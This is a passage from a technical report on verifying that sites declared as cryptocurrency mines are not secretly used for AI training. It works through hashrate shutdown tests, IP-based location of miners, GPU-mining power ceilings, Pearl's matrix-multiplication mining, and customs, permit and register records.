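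A site that kept running may still have been mining. Hashrate Index's *Top 10 Bitcoin Mining Countries of 2026* (2026) puts American mining at about 400 EH/s that January. If nearly all of the missing 200 EH/s was American, about half of the country's mining continued through the storm.

The pool figures can't show whether a particular site is mining. A 100 MW mine with machines that use 20 joules per terahash produces 4.76 EH/s, or about 2% of the hashrate Foundry lost. If that mine stopped, the pool's total would not visibly change.

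Even if a verifier had hourly meter readings from the site and hourly hashrate from the operator's pool account, a drop in both on the same Saturday would be weak evidence that the mining happens there. Thousands of machines across the country stopped that Saturday, so the site's meter readings would match almost any American miner's account. A power failure could also have caused the drop, and it would have stopped AI chips as well. Blockspace counted about 253,000 customers without electricity in Tennessee.

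### A shutdown at a time the verifier chooses

A verifier can run a shutdown test when other miners have no reason to stop, which avoids the problem of everyone stopping together. The verifier asks the operator, with little warning, to switch off the mining machines in one hall or across the whole site, and watches the electricity meter and the pool account. Nobody appears to have published a trial of this test on a mine, but the expected results follow from how mining works.

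At the 100 MW example site, the metered power should fall to 1 or 2 MW within minutes, because the fans stop along with the machines. The account's hashrate should fall from 4.76 EH/s to zero at the same time. Dividing the lost power by the lost hashrate gives about 20.7 joules per trillion hashes, which is about right for 20-joule machines and their cooling.

The restart is a second test, since power and hashrate should both return to their earlier levels. Power should return first and hashrate a few minutes later, because each machine has to start its chips, settle on a speed and fetch work from the pool. If the meter returns to 100 MW but the pool account levels off at 4 EH/s, the verifier should ask which machines failed to restart and what is using their electricity.

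Miners should be able to shut down easily. *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (Philpot, 2026) quotes Luxor's chief operating officer, Ethan Vera, as saying that mines can power down "in an instant" and that the AI sites replacing them can't yet do so. Luxor sells services to miners, so Vera has an interest in praising them, but the low cost of a shutdown supports his claim. At late-2026 earnings and $40 a megawatt-hour for electricity, an hour's shutdown would cost a 100 MW mine about $3,300, provided it doesn't have to pay for power it leaves unused.

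### How long the shutdown has to last

Shares arrive at random, so a pool account's hashrate varies a little even when nothing has changed. The shutdown has to last long enough to distinguish the missing shares from this variation.

Suppose the whole account normally sends *R* shares a second and the machines that stop send *r* of them, all at the same difficulty. Over *T* seconds the account loses *rT* shares. When the verifier compares this period with an equal one before the shutdown, luck typically changes the difference by about √(2*RT*). For the loss to be five times as large as that,

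*T* = 50 × *R* ÷ *r*²

Each machine in the table is assumed to make 200 trillion guesses a second, draw 4 kW and send a share every 2.5 seconds. In the last two rows, the site combines its machines' work and sends the pool only one share every 2.5 seconds, at a much higher difficulty.

| Machines that stop | Account they belong to | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole 100 MW site | The site's own | Under a second |
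| One 5 MW hall | The site's own | 2 seconds |
| One 5 MW hall | A company's, with 40 EH/s in total | 16 seconds |
| One 1 MW container | A company's, with 40 EH/s in total | 7 minutes |
| Whole 100 MW site | The site's own, with combined shares | 2 minutes |
| Half of that site | The site's own, with combined shares | 8 minutes |

These times are long enough to show that the hashrate fell, but measuring how far it fell takes longer. An accuracy of 1% requires 10,000 shares, and an account that receives one share every 2.5 seconds needs about seven hours to collect them. If the machines send their own shares, the whole site sends 10,000 in about a second.

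How the pool reports its figures matters more than luck. If an account page shows only hourly averages, a half-hour shutdown will look like a 50% fall. The verifier can ask the pool for readings by the minute or keep the machines off for more than an hour. Some mines take up to 20 minutes to change their load, so if the pool provides readings by the minute, half an hour fully off with 20 minutes allowed on either side should be enough.

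The hashrate of a large company's account also changes for ordinary reasons, such as repairs at its other sites. A 0.5% drift in a 40 EH/s account is 0.2 EH/s, almost as much as a 5 MW hall produces. The company could give the site its own pool account for the test, and the verifier could repeat the shutdown at several random times. If an unrelated fall of the right size happens once a day, the chance of one in a given five-minute window is about 1 in 290. The chance of this happening in all of three separate tests is about 1 in 24 million.

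Those odds rule out coincidence, but a determined operator could still fake the result, so inspectors should be in the hall when the machines stop.

### The power that stays on

A shutdown also improves the estimate of unexplained power, which otherwise depends heavily on the machines' efficiency. With the mining machines off, the meter measures everything else directly. If it still reads 10 MW, and an inspector can account for 2 MW of lights, pumps and office equipment, something else is using 8 MW, enough to run about 6,000 H100s.

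The meter can't show what is still drawing power. It may be a declared AI hall, cooling equipment that takes time to stop, or mining machines that the operator forgot to turn off. An inspector can find out by following the cables while the rest of the site is off.

The power that went off wasn't necessarily all used for mining. Suppose the meter at this site fell by 90 MW while the account lost 4 EH/s. If an inspector had measured 20 J/TH for the machines and a further 5% for cooling, mining would explain only 84 MW of the fall. The other 6 MW stopped at the same moment but had produced no hashes, as would happen if someone had paused a group of AI chips. This check depends on knowing the machines' efficiency, so the shutdown doesn't replace the inspection.

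Shutting down one hall at a time would show how much of the hashrate each hall produces. With 20 equal halls, each test would interrupt only 5% of the mining, and the verifier could spread the tests over weeks. The verifier should first visit any hall that draws power but whose shutdown doesn't lower the hashrate shown in the pool account.

### Locating miners by their internet connections

Miners have to connect to their pool over the internet, so the pool's operator can see each connection's IP address, the number that tells the network where to send replies. Databases can usually match an IP address to a country, and the internet provider knows which customer was using it.

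Some early studies instead looked up the pool's address. *Promoting Rigour in Blockchains Energy & Environmental Footprint Research* (2022), a review of this literature, criticises researchers who placed all of a pool's mining at its central server. Anyone can join a pool from anywhere, so the server's location is weak evidence of where the machines are.

The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance based its mining map, which covers September 2019 to January 2022, on miners' own addresses. The mining pools BTC.com, Poolin, ViaBTC and Foundry took part at various times. Each converted its customers' addresses into an average hashrate for each country and sent Cambridge only those averages. The sample covered 32–38% of the world's hashrate, and Cambridge assumed the rest had the same distribution.

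The map has known errors because some miners disguise their addresses. Germany and Ireland had persistently high shares, although Cambridge knew of no significant mining in either. One pool's figures for the Chinese province of Zhejiang were so distorted that Cambridge divided that hashrate among other provinces.

The largest anomaly followed China's crackdown on mining in June 2021. China's reported share of the network's hashrate fell to zero in July and August, then returned to more than 20% in September. Twenty percent of the network's August hashrate was about 24 EH/s, which would have needed at least 700 MW even with Antminer S19 Pros. Cambridge doubted that miners could have found or built that much hidden capacity in a month. More probably, many had kept mining and hidden their locations.

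*Explaining Sustained Blockchain Decentralization with Quasi-Experiments* (2025) argues that widespread concealment is unlikely because the map's figures for China roughly match changes in the world's total hashrate. The total did fall sharply, so many Chinese miners certainly stopped. But that doesn't explain how a fifth of the world's mining could reappear in China within a month, so Cambridge's explanation is more convincing.

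Cambridge argues that such distortions are usually moderate, because an indirect connection delays miners' work and costs them money. It makes an exception for sudden political shocks, which give miners a stronger reason to hide. An agreement to limit AI training could give some operators a similar reason, so a verifier should be more cautious than someone studying the industry in normal times.

### Newer estimates by country

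Hashrate Index publishes a more recent map, which weights and combines pool data, sales of mining machines and data on the software they run. Philpot reports that in the third quarter of 2026 the United States had 36.7% of the world's hashrate, Russia 17.2% and China 12.2%, despite its ban.

Cambridge Judge Business School's 2024 survey of mining companies gives a rough check on Hashrate Index's 2026 figure for the US share. The companies surveyed had 48% of the world's hashrate, and 75.4% of that was in the United States. This comes to 36% of the world total, not counting American miners that didn't respond. Hashrate Index's figure is therefore plausible, and if anything a little low unless mining has since moved abroad.

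Changes over time are less reliable. Philpot reports that American mining rose 7% in a year, to 345 EH/s. A newsletter, inbitcoinwetrust (2026), reports that Hashrate Index's next update, on 5 October, showed a 14% fall over a year, to 335 EH/s. The comparisons are only one quarter apart, so both can be right only if the estimate for 2025 rose from 323 to 389 EH/s in that time, which is possible but fast. A change in the data or the method could also have caused some of the jump.

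A verifier can use these maps to check claims about a whole country. Hashrate Index gives Norway about 16 EH/s, which takes roughly 320 MW with machines that use 20 joules per terahash. If Norwegian operators together claimed to use 1,000 MW for mining, the verifier would have good reason to look more closely. The maps are no use for checking a single site, because the example mine's 4.76 EH/s is only 1.4% of the American total.

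### China's search for hidden mines

Later in 2021, Chinese regulators used internet connections to find individual miners. They knew the addresses of the large pools, so they could ask the state telecoms companies which customers were connecting to those addresses. The Block's *China’s escalated crypto mining crackdown sparks a new round* (2021) describes what appears to be a page from an investigation in Shanghai. The page lists miners' addresses beside those of their pools and the coins they were thought to be mining. Some miners said that their internet provider had phoned them and then sent staff to look.

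Jiangsu province found 4,502 addresses this way. Forkast, a cryptocurrency news site, reports that the authorities measured about 137 megabits per second of traffic to pools. According to Fortune's *Hundreds of banned crypto miners were using electricity at China’s state firms* (2021), the mining used about 260,000 kilowatt-hours a day, and about a fifth of the addresses belonged to public institutions.

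That is an average of 10.8 MW, or 2.4 kW per address, so most of these were very small operations. The Block reports their combined hashrate as just over 10,000 TH/s, which Antminer S19 Pros could have produced with 0.3 MW. Unless one of the official figures was wrong, most of the electricity must have gone to something other than efficient Bitcoin mining, probably coins mined with GPUs.

Connecting to a pool doesn't prove that someone is running a mine. Zhejiang's investigators traced 184 addresses to 77 public bodies and then visited them. They found that 34 had been mining deliberately, while another 32 had computers on which malware was mining without their knowledge. The investigators could tell these two groups apart only by visiting.

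Regulators can also look for the kind of messages miners and pools exchange, even if they don't recognise the pool's address. *Research on the behavior monitoring of virtual currency mining Trojan* (Zhou, Dong and colleagues, 2022) combined this approach with lists of known threats to find infected computers. Looking for these messages requires access to the network traffic, which a telecoms company has but a foreign verifier usually doesn't.

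Unlike the Chinese regulators, the verifier of a declared mine already knows where the site is and must check whether enough mining traffic leaves it. The amount of data is a poor measure, because a site can report the same work as a few difficult shares or many easy ones. The verifier would need to add up the difficulty of the shares sent over the site's own internet line and compare the total with the pool's records for the same minutes. If the line carried only half of the work credited to the account, the operator would have to explain where the other half came from.

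## When the claim is that GPUs are mining

A hall that contains only Bitcoin ASICs cannot be used for training. A hall of GPUs is harder to judge, because GPUs can switch between mining and training within minutes and look the same doing either.

The type of GPU still helps a verifier. Gaming cards are poorly suited to large training runs, so it matters less whether they are really mining. Thousands of H100s with fast links between them are more worrying, because a miner has no use for the links. The verifier can then ask whether GPU mining anywhere in the world uses as much electricity as that hall, and why the owner would mine when AI companies pay so well for the chips.

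### What happened to Ethereum's hashrate

Harper and Vera (2022), in *How Much ETH Hashrate Can Ethereum Classic and Other Coins Absorb?*, put Ethereum's hashrate at 874 TH/s on 6 September 2022, nine days before the Merge. They estimated that the average machine used 2.55 joules per million hashes (J/MH), so the network drew about

874 × 10^6 MH/s × 2.55 J/MH ≈ 2,230 MW

Each coin's hash function takes a different amount of work, so this hashrate can't be compared with Bitcoin's.

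Most of these machines could mine other coins, but a coin pays out a fixed number of units a day however many machines compete for them. New machines can join only until the average miner's income no longer covers the electricity:

break-even hashrate in MH/s = daily payout in dollars ÷ (0.024 × J/MH × price per kWh)

The factor 0.024 converts watts into kilowatt-hours per day. With electricity at $0.06 per kWh, Harper and Vera calculated that Ethereum Classic, Ravencoin and Ergo could together absorb 139 TH/s of Ethereum's hashrate, and all other coins less than 1 TH/s. That would leave 734 TH/s, or 84%, with nothing profitable to mine. Assuming average efficiency, those machines had been drawing about 1,870 MW.

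Many miners tried anyway. CriptoNoticias reports that Ethereum Classic's hashrate peaked at 306 TH/s on 15 September, the day of the Merge, and fell to 164 TH/s within ten days. Harper and Vera had estimated that average machines could break even at up to 282 TH/s on very cheap electricity ($0.03 per kWh). At $0.06 the limit halves to 141 TH/s, so the hashrate had fallen most of the way to the level their model implied for that price.

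EthereumPoW, a new coin that kept Ethereum's old mining rules, peaked at 79 TH/s and then dropped to 47 TH/s, according to CryptoSlate's *Miners flee PoW tokens as token prices tank, GPU value flounders*. EthereumPoW and Ethereum Classic then had about 211 TH/s together, a quarter of Ethereum's former total, and some of that hashrate had already been mining Ethereum Classic before the Merge. Ravencoin and Ergo took some more, but the forecast that most of Ethereum's hashrate would go offline looks right.

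Many owners sold their GPUs, and used prices in China fell by as much as 40%. A miner quoted by The Block estimated that Ethereum had provided 95% of GPU miners' income. For more than three years afterwards, no other GPU-mined coin came close to replacing that income.

### The ceiling on GPU mining

A coin's hashrate is public, so a verifier can estimate how much electricity its miners would use worldwide if they all had good GPUs. Adding up the estimates for all the coins gives a ceiling to compare with a site's claim. This section uses the example of a site that claims to use 50 MW for GPU mining.

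Ravencoin and ten smaller coins share a mining function called KawPow. *KAWPOW*, from the mining-profit tracker MiningBoard, lists hashrates for 1 November 2026 that add up to 727 GH/s (727,000 MH/s), including 499 GH/s for Ravencoin and 172 GH/s for Quai. *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 4080*, from the pool operator Kryptex, lists that card at 46 MH/s and 260 watts, or 5.65 J/MH. At that efficiency, mining all eleven coins would take only 4.1 MW.

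Ergo needs even less power. MiningBoard's *Ergo ERG* lists a network hashrate of 604 GH/s on one day in 2026, and Kryptex's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5060* lists 113 MH/s for a card rated at 145 watts. If the whole network ran at that card's 1.28 J/MH, it would draw 0.8 MW.

Ethereum Classic looks much bigger until the verifier subtracts the ASICs. MiningBoard's *Ethereum Classic Mining Hardware* gives 183 TH/s on 6 November 2026, which would take 467 MW with GPUs at the 2022 average of 2.55 J/MH. But the coin pays all its miners only about $77,000 a day:

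(86,400 ÷ 13 seconds per block) × 1.6384 coins × $7.08 ≈ $77,000

Spread over 467 MW, that revenue is less than $7 per megawatt-hour, far below what almost anyone pays for electricity. Million Miner's *Etchash Mining Profit Calculator*, a 2024 listing, includes an ASIC that makes 5.8 GH/s at 1,900 watts, or 0.33 J/MH. If every miner had one, the network would draw 60 MW and earn about $54 per megawatt-hour. ASICs therefore probably do nearly all of this mining. Even ASICs have little margin, and most of those in MiningBoard's *Etchash* lose money at $100 per megawatt-hour.

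A new coin called Pearl changes the total. Its miners multiply tables of numbers instead of computing ordinary hashes. Its network had reached 83.66 EH/s by 14 November 2026, according to MiningBoard's *PearlHash*. Kryptex's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 4090 D GPU* lists that card at 275 TH/s and 425 watts, or 1.55 joules per trillion hashes (J/TH). At that efficiency, Pearl's network would need about 129 MW.

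| Coins | Network hashrate | Date | Energy per hash | Power with GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ravencoin, Quai and nine other KawPow coins | 727 GH/s | 1 November 2026 | 5.65 J/MH | 4.1 MW |
| Ergo | 604 GH/s | 2026 | 1.28 J/MH | 0.8 MW |
| Ethereum Classic | 183 TH/s | 6 November 2026 | 2.55 J/MH | Near zero after subtracting ASICs |
| Pearl | 83.66 EH/s | 14 November 2026 | 1.55 J/TH | 129 MW |
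| Total | | | | About 134 MW |

MiningBoard also lists NOCK, a small coin that uses the same mining function as Pearl and has a hashrate of 13.86 EH/s. Mining at that rate would take 21 MW, or about $50,000 of electricity a day at $0.10 per kWh, but miners earn only about $5,000 a day from NOCK. The same machines are probably mining Pearl at the same time, so adding NOCK would count their electricity twice.

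Without Pearl, the total is about 5 MW, a tenth of the site's claimed use. Even if the GPUs used five times as much energy per hash, the total would be only 25 MW. An operator who claimed to be mining these coins with 50 MW would almost certainly be wrong about the coins, the power or both.

The table leaves out several coins that Kryptex's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 3080 12GB GPU* lists as suitable for GPUs, including Conflux, IronFish, Tari, Xelis, Nexa and EthereumPoW. EthereumPoW's hashrate of 47 TH/s in September 2022 would have drawn 120 MW at the average efficiency of the time, so a verifier would need its current hashrate before relying on the total.

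A quick way to check a claim that the site is mining a particular coin is to compare the coin's total payouts with the site's power bill. At $40 per megawatt-hour, the site's electricity costs $48,000 a day. Ergo pays all its miners about $650 a day, and the KawPow coins together pay about $3,500. Even an operator who received all of these payouts would lose most of the money spent on power.

A claim to be mining Pearl could be true. With 50 MW of cards as efficient as the RTX 4090 D, the site would produce 32 EH/s, or 39% of Pearl's hashrate, and earn about 375,000 coins a day. A pool could easily confirm whether one customer was supplying that much of the hashrate. With older cards, the site's share would be smaller. *The Usefulness Gap in Proof-of-Useful-Work* (Basu, 2026) estimates Pearl's power use from the RTX 3090, a gaming card from 2020, using an efficiency that works out to 4.7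 J/TH. At that efficiency, 50 MW would produce 13% of the hashrate.

The test's result depends on the date. Basu found 24 EH/s on the network at the end of May 2026, which efficient cards could have produced with 37 MW, so a claim to be running 50 MW of those cards would have failed the test then but passed it in November. Pearl could also grow much further, because its payouts of about $1.5 million a day would cover the electricity for about 620 MW at $0.10 per kWh.

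### What the owner gives up by mining

Even if enough mining exists to explain the electricity, the owner may have been able to earn far more by renting the chips out for AI work. MiningBoard estimates that on 14 November an H100 SXM, the version in Nvidia's large servers, earned $8.77 a day from mining Pearl, after electricity at $0.10 per kWh. At its full 700 watts the chip uses $1.68 of electricity a day, so it earned about $10.45 before that cost. Renting it out would have brought in $38.45 a day.

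The older coins are even less profitable to mine. On 1 November the same chip would have lost $1.28 a day mining KawPow coins, while its rental value was $47.31.

At Scher and Thiergart's 1.3 kW per chip, a 50 MW site could hold about 38,000 H100s. An owner who mined Pearl instead of renting them out would give up about $30 a day per chip, or $1.1 million a day in total. The loss could be larger because, if these chips were new to Pearl, they would add about 24 EH/s to the network and reduce every miner's income per hash by about 22%.

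MiningBoard's rental figures depend on the owner finding a customer, but they don't seem inflated. On vast.ai, a marketplace for renting GPUs, Basu found H100s on offer at the end of May from $1.47 an hour, or $35 a day, with a median of $4.18 an hour.

Mining compared much better with renting when Pearl was new. Basu estimates that an H100 could then mine 2.15 coins an hour. Those coins were worth $3.66 at the peak price of $1.70 on 28 May, more than twice the lowest rent, and $1.63 at a later price of $0.76, still slightly above it. He cites a miner who moved five RTX 5090 gaming cards from an AI rental service to Pearl, which made sense for a while. Tom's Hardware (2026) reported that such a card could bring in about $33.80 a day in late May. By mid-November it earned $3.94 a day from mining after electricity, compared with $10.70 from renting.

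Basu's mining rates may be too high. He assumes that an RTX 3090 earns 0.26 coins an hour, but when he rented several for $5.70 in total, his pool paid him only 1.25 coins. At the hourly prices he gives, that is about 0.04 to 0.06 coins per card per hour. Some of the earnings may not have arrived yet, because the pool uses the pay-per-last-N-shares method, but the gap is large. Where possible, a verifier should use the operator's actual payouts instead of an online calculator.

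### When unprofitable mining may be sincere

An operator who is losing money can still be telling the truth about mining. Someone who already owns old gaming cards may be choosing between mining and leaving them switched off, since AI customers may not want them. At the KawPow income of early November, an RTX 4080 breaks even when electricity costs about $35 per megawatt-hour, so a miner paying less could make a small profit.

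Electricity contracts can also make mining reasonable. If the operator has to pay for a fixed amount of power even when it goes unused, any mining income reduces the loss. Core Scientific's managers gave a similar reason for running their last Bitcoin machines. Mining can also be reasonable for a few days or weeks between customers, or while the operator tests new GPUs.

Some miners are betting that the coin will become more valuable. Pearl's price rose from $0.30 to $1.70 and fell back to $0.61 within ten days in May. Basu compares mining it at a loss to buying an option on the price. But investors can usually just buy the coin, so a bet on its price doesn't explain mining it when mining costs more than buying.

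These reasons are most convincing for cheap cards, small sites and short periods. They are much less convincing for a hall of new H100s that has supposedly been mining for months, because each month would cost the owner of a 50 MW site more than $30 million in lost rent. A verifier could reasonably ask that owner for the contracts, the payouts and a list of customers who had declined to rent the chips.

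### Earlier attempts to make mining useful

Bitcoin's hashes have no use outside mining. Researchers have long looked for a proof of useful work, in which the computation that earns coins also produces something people want. But useful results tend to be hard to check, an observation Basu attributes to a 2022 survey by Hoffmann.

Some designers proposed that miners train AI models. In 2019 Baldominos and Saez described Coin.AI, which would award a block to a miner who trained a model that scored above a set threshold. In 2020 Lihu and colleagues proposed a network whose clients would submit models and pay miners to train them. Testing a finished model is fairly quick, but training doesn't divide easily into the millions of small, independent attempts that mining requires. Basu makes this objection to Proof-of-Learning, a related scheme from 2021 that uses saved copies of a model as evidence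 of training, and adds that checking the copies takes a lot of computation.

Newer training schemes face similar trade-offs. *Substituting Proof of Work in Blockchain with Training-Verified Collaborative Model Computation* (2025) would have miners train parts of a model in 20-minute rounds. A server would judge their contributions and hold a weighted lottery, so the miners would have to trust whoever ran the server. *SEDULity* (2025) also uses machine learning and describes an extension to multiplying matrices (tables of numbers). It warns that a miner might take longer to download a large matrix than to multiply it.

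### Mining by multiplying matrices

*Proofs of Useful Work from Arbitrary Matrix Multiplication* (Komargodski, Schen and Weinstein, 2025) proposes using the matrix multiplications that make up most AI computing as the mining work. A miner could then run its normal AI job and earn coins for the same computation.

Suppose the miner wants to multiply two matrices, A and B, each with *n* rows and *n* columns. The network supplies an unpredictable number, and the miner hashes it together with A and B to produce two more matrices, E and F, which act as random noise. The miner adds the noise and multiplies:

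(A + E)(B + F) = AB + AF + E(B + F)

The noise stops the miner from preparing the answer in advance. To get AB, the miner has to calculate the last two terms and subtract them. If E and F were completely random, this would take two more full multiplications, so an honest miner would do three times as much work as someone who only wanted the coins and didn't recover AB.

Komargodski and colleagues therefore use a simpler kind of noise. They build E by multiplying a tall, narrow matrix with *r* columns by a short, wide one with *r* rows, and build F in the same way. Subtracting this noise takes about 4*n*²*r* multiplications, compared with *n*³ for the main job. They give 40,000 as the size of the largest matrices in language models. With *r* = 128, a value that Basu used in his tests of Pearl, the extra work is

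4 × 128 ÷ 40,000 ≈ 1.3%

The simpler noise would let a miner cheat by filling A and B with zeros, leaving only E times F, which is quick to calculate. To prevent this, the protocol hashes the intermediate results of a block-by-block multiplication instead of just the final answer, so the miner has to go through all the steps. Komargodski and colleagues conjecture, but haven't proved, that no shortcut gives a cheat a significant advantage.

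Under that conjecture, multiplying zeros takes as much work as multiplying the numbers from an AI model and earns the same reward. The protocol lets miners choose their own matrices and doesn't check whether anyone has a use for the result.

### What Pearl has achieved so far

Pearl is a coin that uses this design. Philpot (2026) dates its launch to 27 April 2026 and calls it the first of its kind to run at any real scale. Together AI, which rents out AI computing, became a partner and said that GPUs could train and run models while earning coins "at no additional cost".

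Basu found little sign of this among the miners. Pearl's checking software checks that the numbers are in the allowed range, the multiplication is correct and the result meets the difficulty target. It accepted all 20 of his test proofs made from random matrices. He then wrote a mining program that did no AI work, and a pool accepted 44 of its shares.

He also searched the most popular mining program for text associated with AI software and found none, though he found 4,803 pieces of text related to mining. The GPUs used only 2.7 to 3.7 gigabytes of memory while mining, and he would expect a language model on this scale to need 16 to 40 gigabytes. He concludes that the network, which drew an estimated 112 MW, produced "zero useful AI computation".

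This is good evidence about the popular program but not about every miner. Basu examined 8,012 workers (the machines listed in pool accounts) belonging to the 15 largest miners in one pool, which had about a fifth of the network's hashrate. He judged their hardware by speed and classed only 289 as H100s or newer data-centre chips. Even that count is uncertain, because several cheap cards reporting together could look like one H100.

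Together AI's service is the most important possible exception. It offers cheaper access to a language model by covering part of the cost with Pearl income. Basu says the service's GPUs run the model separately from the mining network, and calls the arrangement a financial subsidy. But Pearl's reference software can already combine mining with running a model, so a verifier would need to examine Together AI's machines before ruling out that they do both at once.

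Most miners currently have a reason not to run a model while they mine. Basu estimates that doing so would cut their hashrate by 10–30%, far more than the overhead in the theoretical design. But an AI company that already earns $38 a day from an H100 would add about $7 a day by mining on the same chip, even if it made only 70% of November's Pearl income. Useful mining could therefore become common if the software works well with customers' models.

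### Why a Pearl share doesn't rule out AI work

A verifier can subtract the electricity behind Bitcoin shares because hashing has no role in AI. A Pearl share shows that a machine multiplied matrices, but those matrices could have come from an AI model. So the operator could truthfully say that the GPUs mined all day even if they were also doing AI work.

The formula for unexplained power would then give the wrong answer. If the operator of a 50 MW site proved enough Pearl hashrate to account for all the site's electricity, the formula would give zero unexplained power. Yet 38,000 H100s running at 35% of full speed for 90 days could do about 10^26 FLOP, ten times the threshold in the EU's AI Act. Unless the operator can show what was in the matrices, the verifier should treat Pearl mining as possible AI computing and leave its electricity in the unexplained total.

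Pearl's present rules are better suited to running a finished model than to training one. They require whole numbers from −64 to 64, and developers often convert finished models to small whole numbers to save memory. Training usually relies on decimal numbers with a wider range. This makes a training run disguised as Pearl mining less likely for now, but the underlying idea doesn't require this restriction. Using whole numbers also creates a problem for an agreement that counts only decimal operations, because a model running on whole numbers would add nothing to the total.

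Random-matrix mining needs little memory and no fast links between GPUs, so full memory and heavy traffic between GPUs would be suspicious. GPU telemetry could record both, but it would be useful only if the verifier trusted the readings. The verifier could also test whether the numbers in the matrices look random, but this would be weaker evidence because a determined operator could defeat the test.

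An honest miner might be able to offer stronger evidence. The program Basu examined appears to generate its matrices from a seed, a short number that determines every entry. If the miner saved the seeds, a verifier could recreate the matrices behind a share and check that they match the hash the miner committed to before doing the work. A short random seed can't reproduce the billions of numbers in a trained model, so a match would show that the work behind that share was only mining.

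Shares arise at random from the work, so the verifier could check a random sample of them. If 300 sampled shares all matched their seeds, the verifier could be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of the credited work had used other matrices. The verifier could then subtract the electricity for the credited work, as with Bitcoin, and ask about the rest.

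## Paper records and known cases of misdeclared sites

A site's operator has to tell the utility how much power the site will draw, customs officers what is in the crates, and the tax office what the company sells. The operator often gave this information years before anyone asked about AI training, so a verifier can learn a lot by checking whether the answers agree with each other and with the mining claim.

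### Who holds which records

| Record | Who holds it | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Grid connection application and study | Grid operator or utility | Megawatts requested, start date, and how the equipment behaves when the voltage dips |
| Electricity contract and later changes | Utility or power supplier | Whether the site has agreed to shut down at short notice |
| Building, electrical and air permits | Local and state authorities | New halls, chillers or generators |
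| Customs declarations | Customs authorities | Type, number, value and importer of the machines |
| Tax filings | Tax authorities | What the company sells and what its equipment is worth |
| Leases and loan documents | Operator, tenant and lender | Who controls each hall, and which machines secure the loan |
| Securities filings | Anyone | Contracts, write-offs and construction schedules of listed companies |

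A conversion may not show up in grid records, because the site's total power may stay the same. If 50 MW of GPUs replace 50 MW of ASICs, the operator doesn't need a bigger connection and the utility may have no reason to do a new study. A change in the contract terms is a better clue. If an operator gives up payments for shutting down at short notice, it may have found a customer that can't tolerate interruptions.

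A permit for backup generators is evidence of AI hosting, because mines rarely have backup generators. Fully backing up a 50 MW AI hall takes about 20 diesel generators of 2.5 MW each, and in the United States a group that size generally needs an air pollution permit. Operators sometimes install equipment before they have a permit, as xAI did with extra turbines in Memphis, so a verifier should compare the permits with photographs of the site.

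AI chips are also expensive enough that buying them can leave financial records. At Epoch AI's estimate of $26 million a megawatt, the computers for a 50 MW hall cost about $1.3 billion, which few mining companies could pay without borrowing. American lenders usually register their claim on a borrower's equipment in a public state file, and the entry may describe the machines. A government paying for its own secret project would leave no such entry.

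### Detecting mining from hardware imports

All the major makers of Bitcoin ASICs are in mainland China, so Chinese export records can show which countries are buying mining machines. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) paper *What Drives Crypto Mining?* (Komaromi, Grinberg and colleagues, 2026) uses these records to track mining by country from January 2018 to August 2023.

Customs codes have no category for mining machines, so they used guidance from Bitmain's website and public information about Chinese practice to choose two eight-digit codes, which cover certain computers and processing units. They left a third code out of the main analysis because its goods cost far less per unit and were probably parts.

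The second problem was Hong Kong, which received about 32% of the mainland's exports under the codes but shows little sign of hosting much mining. Komaromi and colleagues treated it as a transit point, so they removed the mainland's shipments to Hong Kong from the data and added Hong Kong's own re-exports to other countries.

They then looked for surges, because a country may import computers steadily for reasons that have nothing to do with mining. For each country, they tried every month from January 2020 to May 2023 as the possible start of a surge. They fitted a straight-line trend to the logarithm of imports before that month and measured how far later imports departed from it:

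excess imports = (log of actual imports − log of imports predicted by the trend) ÷ typical error of the trend

The month that gave the highest average excess from then until August 2023 became the start of the surge.

If the trend predicts 1,000 machines in a month and 2,000 arrive, the difference in natural logarithms is 0.69. The excess is this difference divided by the country's typical error. It is about 2 in a country with fairly steady imports and a typical error of 0.35, but only about 1 in a country with erratic imports and a typical error of 0.7, because a doubling is less unusual there.

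Most of the surges began in 2020. Imports grew fastest in 2021, when the median country bought 43% more than the year before. In an extreme case, Argentina's yearly imports during the 2021–2022 boom were about eight times their 2018–2020 average. Countries with a large share of the imports also tended to have a large share of the hashrate on Cambridge's map, even after Komaromi and colleagues adjusted for the size of their economies. This agreement is encouraging because the two methods have different weaknesses. Miners can disguise their internet addresses, but it is harder to disguise thousands of machines passing through customs.

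The method is less suited to telling mines from AI data centres. One of the two codes covers processing units in general, which could include many AI servers, so a surge in imports might come from either. Komaromi and colleagues found that mining surges depend mainly on coin and hardware prices, which could help a verifier interpret a surge. If imports under these codes jumped in a year when mining income was falling, mining would be a less likely explanation, unless the machines had become much cheaper.

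Prices per unit would help more. A mining machine usually costs a few thousand dollars, while a server with eight H100s would cost roughly $270,000, based on Epoch AI's cost per megawatt and Scher and Thiergart's figure of 1.3 kW per chip. Komaromi and colleagues used unit values to separate machines from parts, and a verifier could use them to separate mining machines from AI servers if the importer declared the values honestly.

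An inspector can check a single site against individual customs declarations, but not against the national totals compiled from them. For example, the operator of a 100 MW mine with 24,000 machines might have import papers for only 16,000. The other 8,000 may have been bought second-hand within the country or moved from another of the operator's sites, and the operator should be able to produce a receipt or a shipping record. Komaromi and colleagues left second-hand trade out of their estimates, and they couldn't measure mining in China because machines made and sold there never cross the border.

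### Registers and compulsory surveys

A government can also require miners to report. Texas passed a law in 2023 that led to a compulsory register of large mines, and the state's Public Utility Commission adopted the rule in November 2024. Mines in ERCOT's area that need more than 75 MW have to report their location, owners and electricity demand. The commission argued that it and ERCOT couldn't keep the grid reliable without knowing where these mines were and how much power they needed.

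The 75 MW threshold is high for a verifier looking for AI training, because a site just below it could run about 57,000 H100s, at Scher and Thiergart's rate, without having to register as a mine. The register relies on owners' reports, but it still gives a verifier a dated statement to check. If the owners stop reporting a site as a mine while its power draw stays the same, the verifier should ask what replaced the mining machines.

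EIA's attempt at a national survey of miners went badly. In January 2024 it obtained emergency approval to ask them about their electricity use, which let it skip the usual public comment period. It argued that the price of bitcoin had risen by about 50% in three months, which would encourage more mining, and that severe cold was already straining the grid. EIA said it couldn't judge the risk without better data.

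Riot and the Texas Blockchain Council, an industry group, sued in February. They argued that there was no emergency, that the form would take much longer than the half-hour EIA had estimated, and that it required confidential business information. A federal judge in Waco temporarily blocked the survey. EIA settled within days, agreeing to destroy the answers it had received and to seek public comment before trying again.

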